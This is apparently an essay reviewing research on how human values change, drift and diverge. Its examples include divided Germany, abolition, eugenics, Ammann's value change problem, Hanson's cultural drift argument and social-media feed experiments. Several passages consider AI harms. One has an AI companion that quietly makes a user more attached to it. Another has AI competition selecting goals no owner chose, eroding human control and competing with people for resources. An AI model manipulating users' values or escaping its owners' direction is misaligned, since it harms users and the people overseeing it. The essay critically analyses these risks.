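Lersch thinks people change permanently as they take on new roles and enter new environments, although that analysis didn't measure those triggers directly. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) studied six of them: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. Using 40 measures of political beliefs and preferences from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Keskintürk compared people who went through each event with similar people who hadn't, or hadn't yet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median effect was 0.01.

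Becoming a parent or losing a job changed people's politics very little. The clearest exceptions followed a first job, after which some views on immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10 and trust in other people fell. These results make the life-events explanation less convincing, at least for political views, but they don't contradict Lersch's finding that adults change.

### Divided Germany

It is hard to tell how much a society's institutions shape its people, because people with different values also build different institutions. Germany's history helps separate the two effects, because the occupying powers decided after 1945 which Germans would live under communism. The two halves reunited in 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated the division and reunification as a natural experiment, in which historical events put people into different conditions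 much as an experimenter might.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln found that East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention than West Germans, even after allowing for who stood to gain economically. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. East German views were moving towards West German ones, and the researchers calculated that the gap would close in one to two generations.

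That forecast, which now looks optimistic, was based on answers to the German Socio-Economic Panel. In 1997 and 2002, its interviewers asked whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to choose the state. By 2002, the gap had narrowed by 4 to 7 points, depending on the question.

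Interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, 27 years after reunification. The gap had narrowed significantly further only in views on the unemployed. At the pace of the 15 years to 2017, those views would meet by about 2025, views on the sick by about 2115, and views on people who need care by about 2225.

Most of the later narrowing came from replacement. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap on the unemployed shrank by 6.8 points across the whole sample, but only by half a point among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years. West Germans also moved towards the East German position, and by 2017 more of them favoured the state on all five questions than in 1997.

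Parents seem to have passed on some of the difference. Among Germans born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, those with an East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and the old. Being born in the East made no clear difference once parents were taken into account. This evidence is thin, since it comes from fewer than 900 young people and having an Eastern parent had no clear effect on answers to the other three questions. But parents' answers predicted their children's on every question.

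The experiment has problems. East and West differed somewhat before the division, and many people left the East before 1961, probably including some who liked communism least. The larger gap among older people doesn't rule out a difference from before the division, since that might also be strongest among the oldest. The narrowing of the gap after 1990 is better evidence that living under a system changes what people want from it. Unemployment was also higher in the East, and allowing for that shrinks the estimated effect of an Eastern background in 1997 by roughly a quarter to a third. The survey first asked these questions in 1997, so nobody knows how much people's views changed in the first seven years after reunification.

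Even so, forty-five years under a radically different state affected East Germans' values, and the effect was still present a generation later. Yet in 2017, most people in both groups gave the same answer about the unemployed (74 percent of East Germans and 69 percent of West Germans).

### Security in youth

Ronald Inglehart, who helped draw the map of world cultures, explained value change by combining two claims. The first is that people give priority to what they lack, so those who can take survival for granted care more about freedom and self-expression. The second is that people largely keep the priorities they form before adulthood.

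Together the claims predict a long delay between a country becoming prosperous and its values changing. If a country becomes prosperous in 1960, people who were 20 that year are 50 in 1990, and only around then will the typical adult have grown up in security. Inglehart's main example was Western Europe after 1945. The generation that grew up with peace and welfare states cared more than its parents about free speech and having a say, and less about order and prices.

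The evidence for settled dispositions fits the claim about upbringing. *The malleability of cultural values* disputes that claim, arguing from panel data and repeated surveys that adults in Western societies change substantially within their own lifetimes. If so, a depression or a sudden boom could alter a country's values in years instead of decades. Lersch found only a small average change, which makes substantial change hard to accept as a general rule. It may be more common in answers to Inglehart's own questions, since those follow current inflation and unemployment.

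Another test, in *Cohort Effects of Democratization on Diffuse Regime Support and Emancipative Values* (Chavez, 2026), compared generations in countries that became democracies at different times. If what people experience between 16 and 25 shapes them for life, tolerance of homosexuality should be flat across generations that turned 26 before democracy came, rise across those that spent some of those years under democracy, and level off across those that spent all ten years under it.

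Tolerance rose smoothly from each generation to the next, with no jump when democracy arrived. It rose even among people whose youth had ended before then. A general trend unrelated to democracy would produce the same pattern. Chavez also found no sign that growing up in a democracy makes people support democracy more.

This is a good test of whether political conditions in youth have a lasting effect, but it doesn't directly test the effect of economic security. For the same reason, it's hard to interpret the finding in *Materialist and Postmaterialist Value Trajectories and Its Determining Factors* (2025) that postmaterialist values, which Inglehart linked to security, have grown stronger in most of 24 post-communist countries. The study looked at people born between 1991 and 2000, the first generation after communism. Inglehart's theory predicts this rise in postmaterialist values, but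 a general trend could also produce it.

In eight European countries, young women have become more liberal while young men lean towards traditional and conservative views, according to the Martens Centre's *Gaining Insights Into the Gender Gap and Orientations of Young European Citizens* (2025). National prosperity can't explain this difference, because these men and women grew up in the same economies in the same years. Fortin-Rittberger, Tepliakova and Zwittlinger, in *Investigating Contextual Explanations for the Gender-Generation Gap in Europe*, suggest that young men feel less secure than they used to and that national income figures don't show this.

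They may be right, and that would save Inglehart's theory. But to test this, researchers would have to measure insecurity first and then predict the values, because they will probably find some insecurity if they look for it only when a group's values surprise them.

### Compared with the pace of AI

Support for banning interracial marriage fell quickly, by roughly 13 points a decade, while some gaps in Germany closed by only about 1 point in a decade. Surveys can also show changes in values that didn't happen. *The Volatility of Survey Measures of Culture and Its Consequences* (Zanella and Bellani, 2019) found that measures built from the World Values Survey fluctuate within countries far more than slow-changing, inherited traits should.

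OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within four years, AI systems went from answering questions in a chat window to working for hours with little supervision. Each group in the General Social Survey also took part for four years, and most answers showed no lasting change in that time. Over four years, young people reaching adulthood replace about 6 percent of adults. Even with the 50-point gap between old and young in the earlier example, that would move national opinion by only about 3 points.

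Values and AI capabilities have no common unit, so we can't sensibly say that one changes ten times as fast as the other. It is more useful to ask who will be using the AI systems of 2036. By the same arithmetic, about 84 percent of the adults alive then are adults now, and if past patterns hold, most of them will have roughly the values they have today. They would probably keep their dislike of cruelty, which is reassuring, but also their grudges, which is less so. This persistence also gives some support to Dai's worry about new powers.

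Past patterns may not hold, though. The German forecast went wrong within 15 years because it assumed a rate measured over five years would continue. Many adults changed their minds about gay rights within a few years when public attention and political leaders shifted. AI might make such shifts more common, by talking to people or by changing how they live. It could also slow generational replacement, which would take twice as long if medicine doubled the length of adult life.

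## Telling value drift from moral progress

How fast values change doesn't show whether they are improving. Hardly anyone in British politics wanted to abolish slavery in 1750, but in 1833 Parliament voted to end it in most of the empire. Eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children, was respectable in the 1920s and disgraced fifty years later. Most people now think that abolition was progress and eugenics was a mistake. They are probably right, but every generation tends to think well of its own values, so a test for moral progress would help.

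### Three tests

There are at least three ways to decide whether a change in values is drift, meaning that it lacks good reasons:

- Reflection test: it is drift if the people who held the earlier values would reject the change after careful thought.
- Process test: it is drift if the change came from manipulation or blind selection instead of reasons and experience. In blind selection, values spread because the groups that hold them have more children or win more wars, whether or not the values are any good.
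- Outcome test: it is drift if the change moved people away from some moral or practical standard, such as less cruelty or a society that lasts.

Suppose Anna falls off her bicycle, hits her head and becomes a kinder person. The change is an improvement by the outcome test but drift by the process test, because it was caused by an injury rather than by a reason to be kinder. The result of the reflection test depends on whether Anna wished she were kinder before the accident.

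### Abolition and eugenics

The same disagreements appear in history.

| Change | Reflection test | Process test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Not drift for most people, but drift for committed slaveholders | Mostly not drift in Britain, more doubtful where Britain used force | Progress if the standard is freedom, a loss if it is national income |
| Rise of eugenics | Drift, if people reflect with accurate facts | Unclear, because bad arguments drove it | Drift |
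| Fall of eugenics | Not drift, except for people who thought some lives were worth less | Mostly not drift | Progress |

Abolition does well on the reflection test because many people already had doubts about slavery. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) reports historian Christopher Brown's view that most eighteenth-century Britons sensed slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. If so, abolition was more a decision to act on existing values than a change in values. A planter who had thought hard about slavery and still approved of it would have rejected abolition. But the people of 1750 also included the slaves, who, Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast, did whatever they could to get free. The result of the test therefore depends on whose reflection counts.

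The British campaign against slavery does fairly well on the process test. It published evidence of cruelty, organised petitions and boycotted slave-grown sugar. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says campaigners concentrated on confronting people with what they already knew but preferred not to think about. It also helped that Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers wanted a stronger identity as a denomination. Brown thinks that ideals alone would have failed, and that abolition also had to seem useful to powerful people. Abroad, Britain relied partly on its navy, which stopped slave ships by force.

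By the outcome test, abolition was enormous progress if the standard is freedom, but it may have been a step backwards if the standard is national income, since many economic historians think British slavery would otherwise have thrived through the nineteenth century. Almost nobody treats the possible loss of income as an argument against abolition, so people who call it progress are clearly judging it by a moral standard.

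Eugenics is harder to classify because nobody had brainwashed the early eugenicists. They had journals, university courses and statistics, and many saw themselves as humane reformers. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and then began murdering disabled patients.

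Their arguments were bad, though. Many of them believed that "feeble-mindedness" was a recessive trait, one that appears only in people who inherit a gene for it from both parents. Even if that had been true, sterilisation would have worked very slowly, because most copies of such a gene are in healthy people. If q is the share of gene copies that cause the condition, and nobody who has the condition ever has children, then:

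share after n generations = q ÷ (1 + n × q)

For a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, q is 0.01, and halving the number of affected people would take about 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, but the sterilisation laws kept spreading.

This is a problem for the process test. If any sincere argument counts as a reason, the rise of eugenics wasn't drift. If only good arguments count, someone has to judge them, and people who disagree about morality will often disagree about which arguments are good.

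The reflection test gives a clearer answer, at least when people have accurate facts. A Victorian who understood the genetics and knew how governments would use eugenics would probably have rejected it. Most eugenicists of 1920 who learned the same things might also have welcomed the movement's fall. The exceptions are those who already thought disabled people's lives were worth less, because better genetics wouldn't have changed their minds.

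### Are there moral truths?

How much those exceptions matter depends on whether anything is right or wrong independently of what people think. Moral realists believe that some things are. For them, the outcome test has a correct answer, and the other two tests help us find it because careful thought and honest argument tend to lead towards the truth. In their view, a planter who would still approve of slavery after endless reflection is mistaken.

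Anti-realists believe that moral standards come from people's attitudes. On this view, anyone who applies the outcome test is measuring how far other people are from the tester's own standard, which tends to favor the tester. If a society's values lie on a line and move one step left or right at random each generation, people's ancestors of 25 generations ago will be about 4 steps away from them on average, and those of 100 generations ago about 8. Looking back, people will see a long movement toward their own values, even though every step was random.

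Anti-realists can still condemn slavery as fiercely as anyone and use the reflection and process tests, but they can't tell the fully reflective planter that he has overlooked a moral fact.

The two views differ more about the future. Suppose people in 2300 approve of something we find horrible. A realist has to consider that they may have discovered a moral truth, and that we may be wrong in a way our own reflection would not reveal. An anti-realist has less reason to defer to them, unless they reached their view by steps we would accept.

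### Was abolition likely?

If values reliably improve as societies become richer and better educated, drift should mostly correct itself. The abolition of slavery is the best-known example of improvement, so it matters whether it was inevitable. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill asks whether abolition was more like electricity, which was almost sure to spread once people understood it, or neckties, which spread around the world but might easily not have. He argues that abolition wasn't inevitable.

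Part of MacAskill's case is economic. In 1944, the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because it was becoming less profitable. MacAskill relies on later work, above all Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977), which found that slavery was still profitable. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who abandoned slavery because it no longer paid.

Another part of the case against inevitability is that a lasting campaign to abolish slavery began only once in history. 80,000 Hours summarises Brown as arguing that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect to see more than one. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because once the British campaign had spread around the world, there was little room for an independent one. The lack of a lasting campaign in the thousands of years before it is better evidence, but industrialisation also began only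 once, and Brown himself finds industrialisation less surprising than abolition. Slaves in Haiti also began a successful revolution in 1791, only a few years after the British campaign took off, which suggests that wider causes were at work in those decades.

Historians mostly agree with MacAskill that abolition wasn't inevitable, but they disagree about where chance came in. Wyman-McCarthy points out that MacAskill stresses the choices of activists, while Brown stresses the historical moment. The American Revolution had filled British politics with talk of liberty and slavery, and losing the colonies made people question what the empire was for. Brown thinks a movement was unlikely to start, but that once one existed, laws against the slave trade became far more likely. He told Asterisk that he now gives the new moral ideas of the eighteenth century more weight than he did in his 2006 book,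 which makes abolition seem a little less dependent on luck.

Patheos' *Branching Paths and Alternate Histories* argues that American slavery would have ended a decade or two later even without the Civil War, because international opinion would have cut a slaveholding South off from trade and investment. This fits Brown's account, because the abolitionist movement had already changed international opinion by the 1860s, and the argument doesn't show that such a movement was bound to arise.

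The strongest challenge to Brown is the link Inglehart and Welzel found between prosperity and values. When his interviewer raised it, Brown dismissed it, replying that the richest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery, as Rome had been. He also thinks the influence may have run the other way, since the campaign against whipping slaves helped turn people against flogging sailors.

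Brown's reply is too hasty. He said he had never seen the survey research, and his examples are societies that were rich for their time but where most people were still poor. Inglehart's theory is about whole populations that grow up taking survival for granted, and no eighteenth-century country had such a population. Twentieth-century prosperity might still have ended slavery if abolitionists hadn't. But the theory may be wrong, and even if it is right, slavery would have lasted another century or more.

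Even if abolition was a lucky accident, it wasn't necessarily value drift. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin partly by luck, and it still cures infections. Similarly, the abolitionists may have been right and also lucky to get a hearing. But if abolition was an accident, we have less reason to hope that values will improve on their own.

### Ammann's value change problem

AI systems can influence what people come to value, so their makers can't wait for philosophers to agree about moral truth. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI makers should build systems that neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She calls this the value change problem.

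Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change by how it happens, so hers is a version of the process test. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the more easily she can slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he understands its appeal. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches whatever a recommendation system puts on and is obsessed with jazz within weeks. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's is in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed the system to make money.

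This gets the easy cases right, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether jazz is good. It also has at least three problems.

People form many of their values in childhood, when they don't choose their upbringing and can't do much to redirect it. Ammann names parenting and education as cases she still has to work through. Until she does, it's unclear whether most human values count as legitimate.

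A second problem is that a person can freely choose terrible values. Someone who came to support eugenics through his reading in 1910, with every opportunity to stop, went through much the same process as Daniel. Ammann could reply that legitimacy is only one requirement among several. That seems right, but then we also have to rely partly on the outcome test.

The third problem matters most for AI. Being free to stop a process gives people little protection if the process also removes their wish to stop. Suppose Anna's AI companion makes her slightly fonder of its company each week. She could delete it at any time, but each week she wants to a little less, and after a year she has changed a great deal. One remedy is to ask Anna beforehand which changes she would welcome, and to ask her again after she has spent time away from the companion. This adds the reflection test to Ammann's process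 test, and I don't see how Ammann's account can do without it.

The duty not to prevent legitimate change is easier to overlook. An AI that screens job applicants will apply a firm's existing criteria more consistently than a person would, but a person might meet an unusual applicant and realise that the criteria were wrong. An AI that faithfully served the British government of 1750 would have helped run the slave trade. If it had also answered every doubt with a good defence of current policy, people might never have listened to the abolitionists.

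Ammann's standard would sometimes rule out changes for the better. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody affected could have steered or stopped the change. She accepts this drawback because an AI allowed to improve people's values without their involvement could do much worse things than leave them unimproved.

### Hanson's cultural drift argument

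The economist Robin Hanson worries about a different kind of drift. His standard is practical: a culture is adaptive if its habits and values help it survive and spread, and maladaptive if they don't. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Cultures evolve by natural selection. People copy each other's habits, and cultures with harmful habits shrink or disappear.
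2. There are far fewer distinct cultures than there were. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly self-sufficient peasant cultures. Nation states merged them into a hundred or two, and the world's elites now share something close to a single culture.
3. Selection between cultures is weaker. Famine, war and disease used to destroy cultures that went wrong, but today's are rich, healthy and mostly at peace.
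4. Conditions change faster. The world economy once took about a thousand years to double and now takes less than twenty.
5. Cultures also change faster from within, because activists and youth movements set out to change them, usually for reasons unrelated to survival.
6. So cultures are drifting into values that are maladaptive.

The argument covers only what people can't easily vary on their own, such as laws and shared expectations about marriage, school and work. Hanson agrees that technology and business practices are improving quickly because firms still compete.

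The more cultures there are, the more likely it is that at least one will avoid a disastrous habit. Suppose each culture has a 10 percent chance of avoiding it, independently of the others. With 100 cultures, at least one is almost certain to avoid it, and the rest can copy that culture or be replaced by it. With five cultures, the chance that at least one avoids it is 41 percent, and with one culture it is 10 percent.

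Falling fertility is Hanson's main evidence. Having descendants is the most basic measure of success in natural selection, and he counts about half a dozen cultural trends that lower fertility, including later parenthood and the expectation that parents give each child a great deal of attention. If a culture starts out well adapted, random drift is more likely to lower fertility than raise it, because most random changes will make the culture worse. However, these trends may share an ordinary cause, such as contraception or longer education, in which case they count as only one piece of evidence.

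Hanson expects the population to shrink, innovation to stall and fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish to take over. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 410 million in 200 years and 13 billion in 300. Hanson estimates that they could dominate within a couple of centuries, but that would require the rest of the population to shrink greatly. The Amish would also have to keep doubling at this rate for 200 years, without many of them leaving or changing their ways.

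The claim that innovation depends on population size is also doubtful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by Hanson's interviewer, quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks that specialised research institutions have made progress less dependent on the number of people. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts that it will arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks are available. His doubt is hard to share now that AI systems do research themselves.

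Hanson's premise about variety also has a problem, because surveys show that countries' values have diverged in recent decades. He could reply that two hundred diverging countries are still far fewer than hundreds of thousands of villages. That is fair, but if fertility is falling in countries whose values are diverging, a shared global culture is a less convincing explanation for the decline.

Selection can also work without killing anyone. People can abandon a harmful custom because they see what it does, or move to a country that does better. Slavery went from normal to illegal everywhere without the slaveholding societies dying out. Hanson is right that such corrections can be slow, particularly when the damage takes generations to appear, but people already know about low fertility.

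### Adaptive and good

Even if every premise were true, adaptive values needn't be good ones. Slavery survived for thousands of years in societies that conquered their neighbours. Hanson's list of possible remedies for low fertility includes for-profit orphanages that could raise children and sell them at 18. He says this isn't his preferred solution and notes that the ban on slavery is an obstacle to it, so by his practical standard the ban might count as part of the problem.

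*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that if the Amish replace today's dominant culture, natural selection is working as it should. It says the things Hanson fears losing, such as open inquiry, democracy and gender equality, matter because people in the present culture value them. A reply in the discussion, apparently from Hanson, accepts this and adds that people who loved Roman culture had reason to prevent its fall, and that thinking about selection helps people see that their own culture is in danger.

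That makes the argument more modest and more convincing. A society has to survive to keep anything else it values, so people who care about open inquiry should care whether a society that practises it can last. It doesn't follow that they should adopt whatever values spread fastest.

### Competition among AIs

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson suggests countering cultural drift through market competition among AIs. Most people won't let markets decide how they raise children or govern themselves, but they might let markets shape AI systems. If many AIs competed for profit, and owners copied the successful ones and dropped the rest, AI cultures would have the variety and strong selection that human cultures have lost. Hanson thinks people could block this by loving AIs so much that they protect them from competition, or by fearing AIs so much that they force them to keep human values.

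Most people would call the second of these alignment. Without alignment, competition could turn human-directed AI into standalone AI by rewarding goals that no owner chose. One commenter on Hanson's post asks why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation is to do without people.

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) explains how that could happen. In 1856, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The belief died out with the community that held it. Kulveit argues that until now, ideas have needed living people to spread them, which has limited how deadly a successful idea can be. Ideas that spread mainly among AIs would not have this limit.

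A critic replies that most of the world's ideas don't need the Xhosa to spread either, and there are now more than nine million Xhosa. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ideas that can spread without people would be actively hostile to them. It is less reassuring if AIs compete for land and energy that people need, because indifference could then do serious harm.

Competition among AIs could be a success by Hanson's standard, because something descended from our civilisation would last and grow. It would be deliberate drift by the process test, since blind selection would determine the values. Most people would probably also reject it on reflection if it left no place for them. Hanson is less worried about this, because he regards AIs as possible descendants who could inherit some of what we care about. But competition would preserve only what gives a competitive advantage, and he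 told his interviewer that he isn't convinced this includes open inquiry, which he most wants to save.

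## Conflicting values between countries, among citizens and within a person

Countries have moved apart on many moral questions. Robin Hanson's single global culture would at least make it easier for an AI to serve human values, because there would be only one set of them.

### Countries

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analyzed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They picked 40 questions about values that the survey asked in all seven waves, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged each country's answers to each question. Countries are diverging on a question if their averages spread out over time.

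The averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Their standard deviation grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. These are among the seven questions where the averages diverged most, which all concern how far individuals may depart from what their group expects.

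Australia and Pakistan are a good example.

| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say obedience is important in children | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Australians at first favoured obedience only slightly more than Pakistanis did, but the gap on divorce was already wide, so Jackson and Medvedev's description of the two countries' first answers as not so different fits only obedience. The countries then diverged on both questions. They moved in opposite directions on obedience, while both became more accepting of divorce, Australia much faster.

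Canada and Hong Kong fit the second pattern. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both places. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. That is an increase of about half in each place, and the gap between them also grew by half.

A growing gap between two countries' values doesn't prove that those values will end up different. Suppose approval of divorce starts rising from the same level in both countries, in 1980 in one and in 2000 in the other, and climbs by one point a year for 40 years in each. The gap reaches 20 points in 2000, stays there until 2020 and disappears by 2040. Someone who surveyed both countries between 1981 and 2022 would see the gap grow and then stop growing.

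The real data partly fit this pattern. Most of the divergence on the seven questions came in the first five waves, and the gaps changed little in the last three. Among 33 countries that took part in each of three decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but not clearly more so in the 2010s. But the slower countries show little sign yet of catching up. Average answers to the seven questions have barely moved in Asia and Africa, and on obedience Pakistan moved in the opposite direction.

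This matters for Inglehart's theory that security and prosperity make people care more about freedom. Richer European countries do have more distinctive values, but Jackson and Medvedev found no such link within Asia or Africa. They suggest that wealth may affect values differently in different regions, but concede that they can't show wealth causes the change. Countries with similar incomes still tend to have similar values. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike, even though values have diverged worldwide. The link between geographic closeness and similar values grew from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 means no link.

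The study's 40 questions don't cover everything people value, and the surveys may miss groups such as indigenous peoples. The countries taking part also changed from wave to wave. Jackson and Medvedev found the same divergence when they looked only at countries that took part many times, so countries that joined later probably don't explain it. But the average change is small. Across all 40 questions, the typical country's distance from the world's midpoint grew by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. The large changes are in a few questions, most of them about attitudes more than values.

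Even so, an AI can't suit everyone by giving them all the same advice on divorce. The midpoint between Australia and Pakistan is about 0.45, which is where Australians were when they were first surveyed but far from what most people in either country think now.

### Citizens

Jackson and Medvedev also checked whether people within each country disagree more than they used to, and found no general trend. Disagreement rose in some countries and fell in others.

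Affective polarisation, the dislike between political camps, can grow even when people disagree no more about policy than before. Suppose Anna thinks the top rate of income tax should be 45 percent and her neighbour thinks it should be 40. Ten years later neither has changed their mind, but Anna would now be upset if her daughter married his son.

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtracting the rating they give other parties from the rating they give their own. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculate in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* that the average gap in the United States rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

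Across 149 surveys of twelve rich democracies over four decades, the gap grew fastest in the United States, by 5.6 points a decade. It also grew in Switzerland (5.1), France (2.6), Denmark (2.1), Canada (1.5) and New Zealand (1.4). It fell slightly in Japan, Australia, Britain and Norway, and by more in Sweden (3.0) and Germany (3.7). Several of these trends are uncertain. Switzerland's rests on only six surveys, and Japan's changes from a slight fall to a steep rise if only the two largest parties are included.

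So growing hostility isn't an inevitable feature of modern democracy, although after 2000 the trend was upward in every country except Britain and Germany. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, which covers 143 elections since the 1960s, reports that feelings towards other parties have generally cooled. This is compatible with a flat or falling gap in some countries, because people may also have come to like their own party less. If ratings of one's own party fall from 80 to 70 and ratings of the others fall from 40 to 30, the gap stays at 40 even though hostility towards other parties has grown.

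In the United States, most of the change is growing dislike of the other party. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the average rating of the other party fell from 41 out of 100 in 2000 to 19 in 2024, though the overall gap didn't noticeably widen in 2024. Americans may also disagree more than they used to. Boxell and colleagues cite a comparison of 17 countries in which the United States had the largest rise in ideological polarisation between 1989 and 2010.

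### Do feed algorithms cause hostility?

People have suspected new media of stirring up hatred since the days of radio, and now they suspect the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. These algorithms promote posts that people are likely to react to, and people react to things that make them angry.

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but after three months neither their affective polarisation nor their disagreement on the issues had changed significantly.

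*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the "echo chamber" theory on 23,377 Facebook users. The experiment cut content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics to 36 percent of the feed, compared with 54 percent in the control group. This had no measurable effect on affective polarisation or on seven other attitudes. Staff of Facebook's owner, Meta, worked on the study, but the company could not block the results.

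*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a more targeted experiment on X, formerly Twitter. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hatred of the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved flagged posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. In all, 1,256 people finished the study.

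People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each effect is about as large as three years of the American trend in feelings toward the other party. The group whose ratings fell saw only about 11 extra hostile posts a day on average. Three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team reordered posts rather than removing them partly because of concerns about censorship.

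The Facebook and X experiments may not contradict each other. Americans' ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of about 35 degrees in 2024, so a change of 2 degrees is only about 0.06 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so their Facebook experiment could have missed an effect this small. The feeds also contained different amounts of politics, which made up about 7 percent of what the median American saw on Facebook but 32 percent of what Piccardi's participants saw on X, partly because the researchers excluded people with hardly any politics in their feeds.

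Piccardi's result also has weaknesses. Its confidence intervals only just exclude zero, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded within a week or two. The extra anger and sadness that participants reported while scrolling had already gone by the time of that survey.

Another experiment on X tested the platform's own algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their political opinions to the right. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because people kept following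 the conservative activists they had found through it. Neither change significantly affected affective polarisation.

This finding makes the 2020 experiments less reassuring. If an algorithm changes people early on and the change lasts, switching it off for three months will make it look harmless. The finding also shows that a feed can change what people think about politics without changing how they feel about the other side.

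Hostile posts seem to make people slightly more hostile, and engagement algorithms promote them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's algorithm showed people more hostility towards the other side than a chronological feed would, and that the posts it selected made them feel worse about that side. But this evidence falls well short of showing that algorithms caused most of the American trend. Boxell and colleagues found that countries where more people started getting news online didn't polarise noticeably faster. Growing hostility was more closely correlated with polarisation among politicians and with growth in the non-white share of the population, though with only twelve countries, both correlations are weak evidence.

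### Conflict within one person

Algorithms that learn from behaviour also encounter conflicting values within each user. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to label the values in the posts they saw. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values (a correlation of 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts with values they ranked lower (a correlation of −0.15).

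Part of the reason may be that people often reply to argue. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies matched them less, and Democrats' replies slightly contradicted their stated values. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. So if Anna, who values kindness, writes "How can you say this?" under a cruel post, the system may learn to show her more cruelty.

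The mismatch was larger for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans. The explanation is also still a guess. The data on participants' own behavior cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs direct testing.

Anna's questionnaire answers may not reflect her real values, either. She might enjoy a good argument more than she admits. An AI that serves her has to weigh her answers against her behavior without any guidance from her on how to do so.

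### When the majority has no stable preference

The obvious way to serve a divided group is to do what most of its members want. Sometimes there is no such thing.

Suppose a town can afford one of three things: more police, a park or a tax cut. It asks an AI to do whatever the majority prefers. The town has 100 voters in three groups.

| Group | Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
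|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired people | 40 | Police | Park | Tax cut |
| Young families | 35 | Park | Tax cut | Police |
| Shopkeepers | 25 | Tax cut | Police | Park |

The AI compares the options two at a time:

- Police beat the park by 65 to 35.
- The park beats the tax cut by 75 to 25.
- The tax cut beats the police by 60 to 40.

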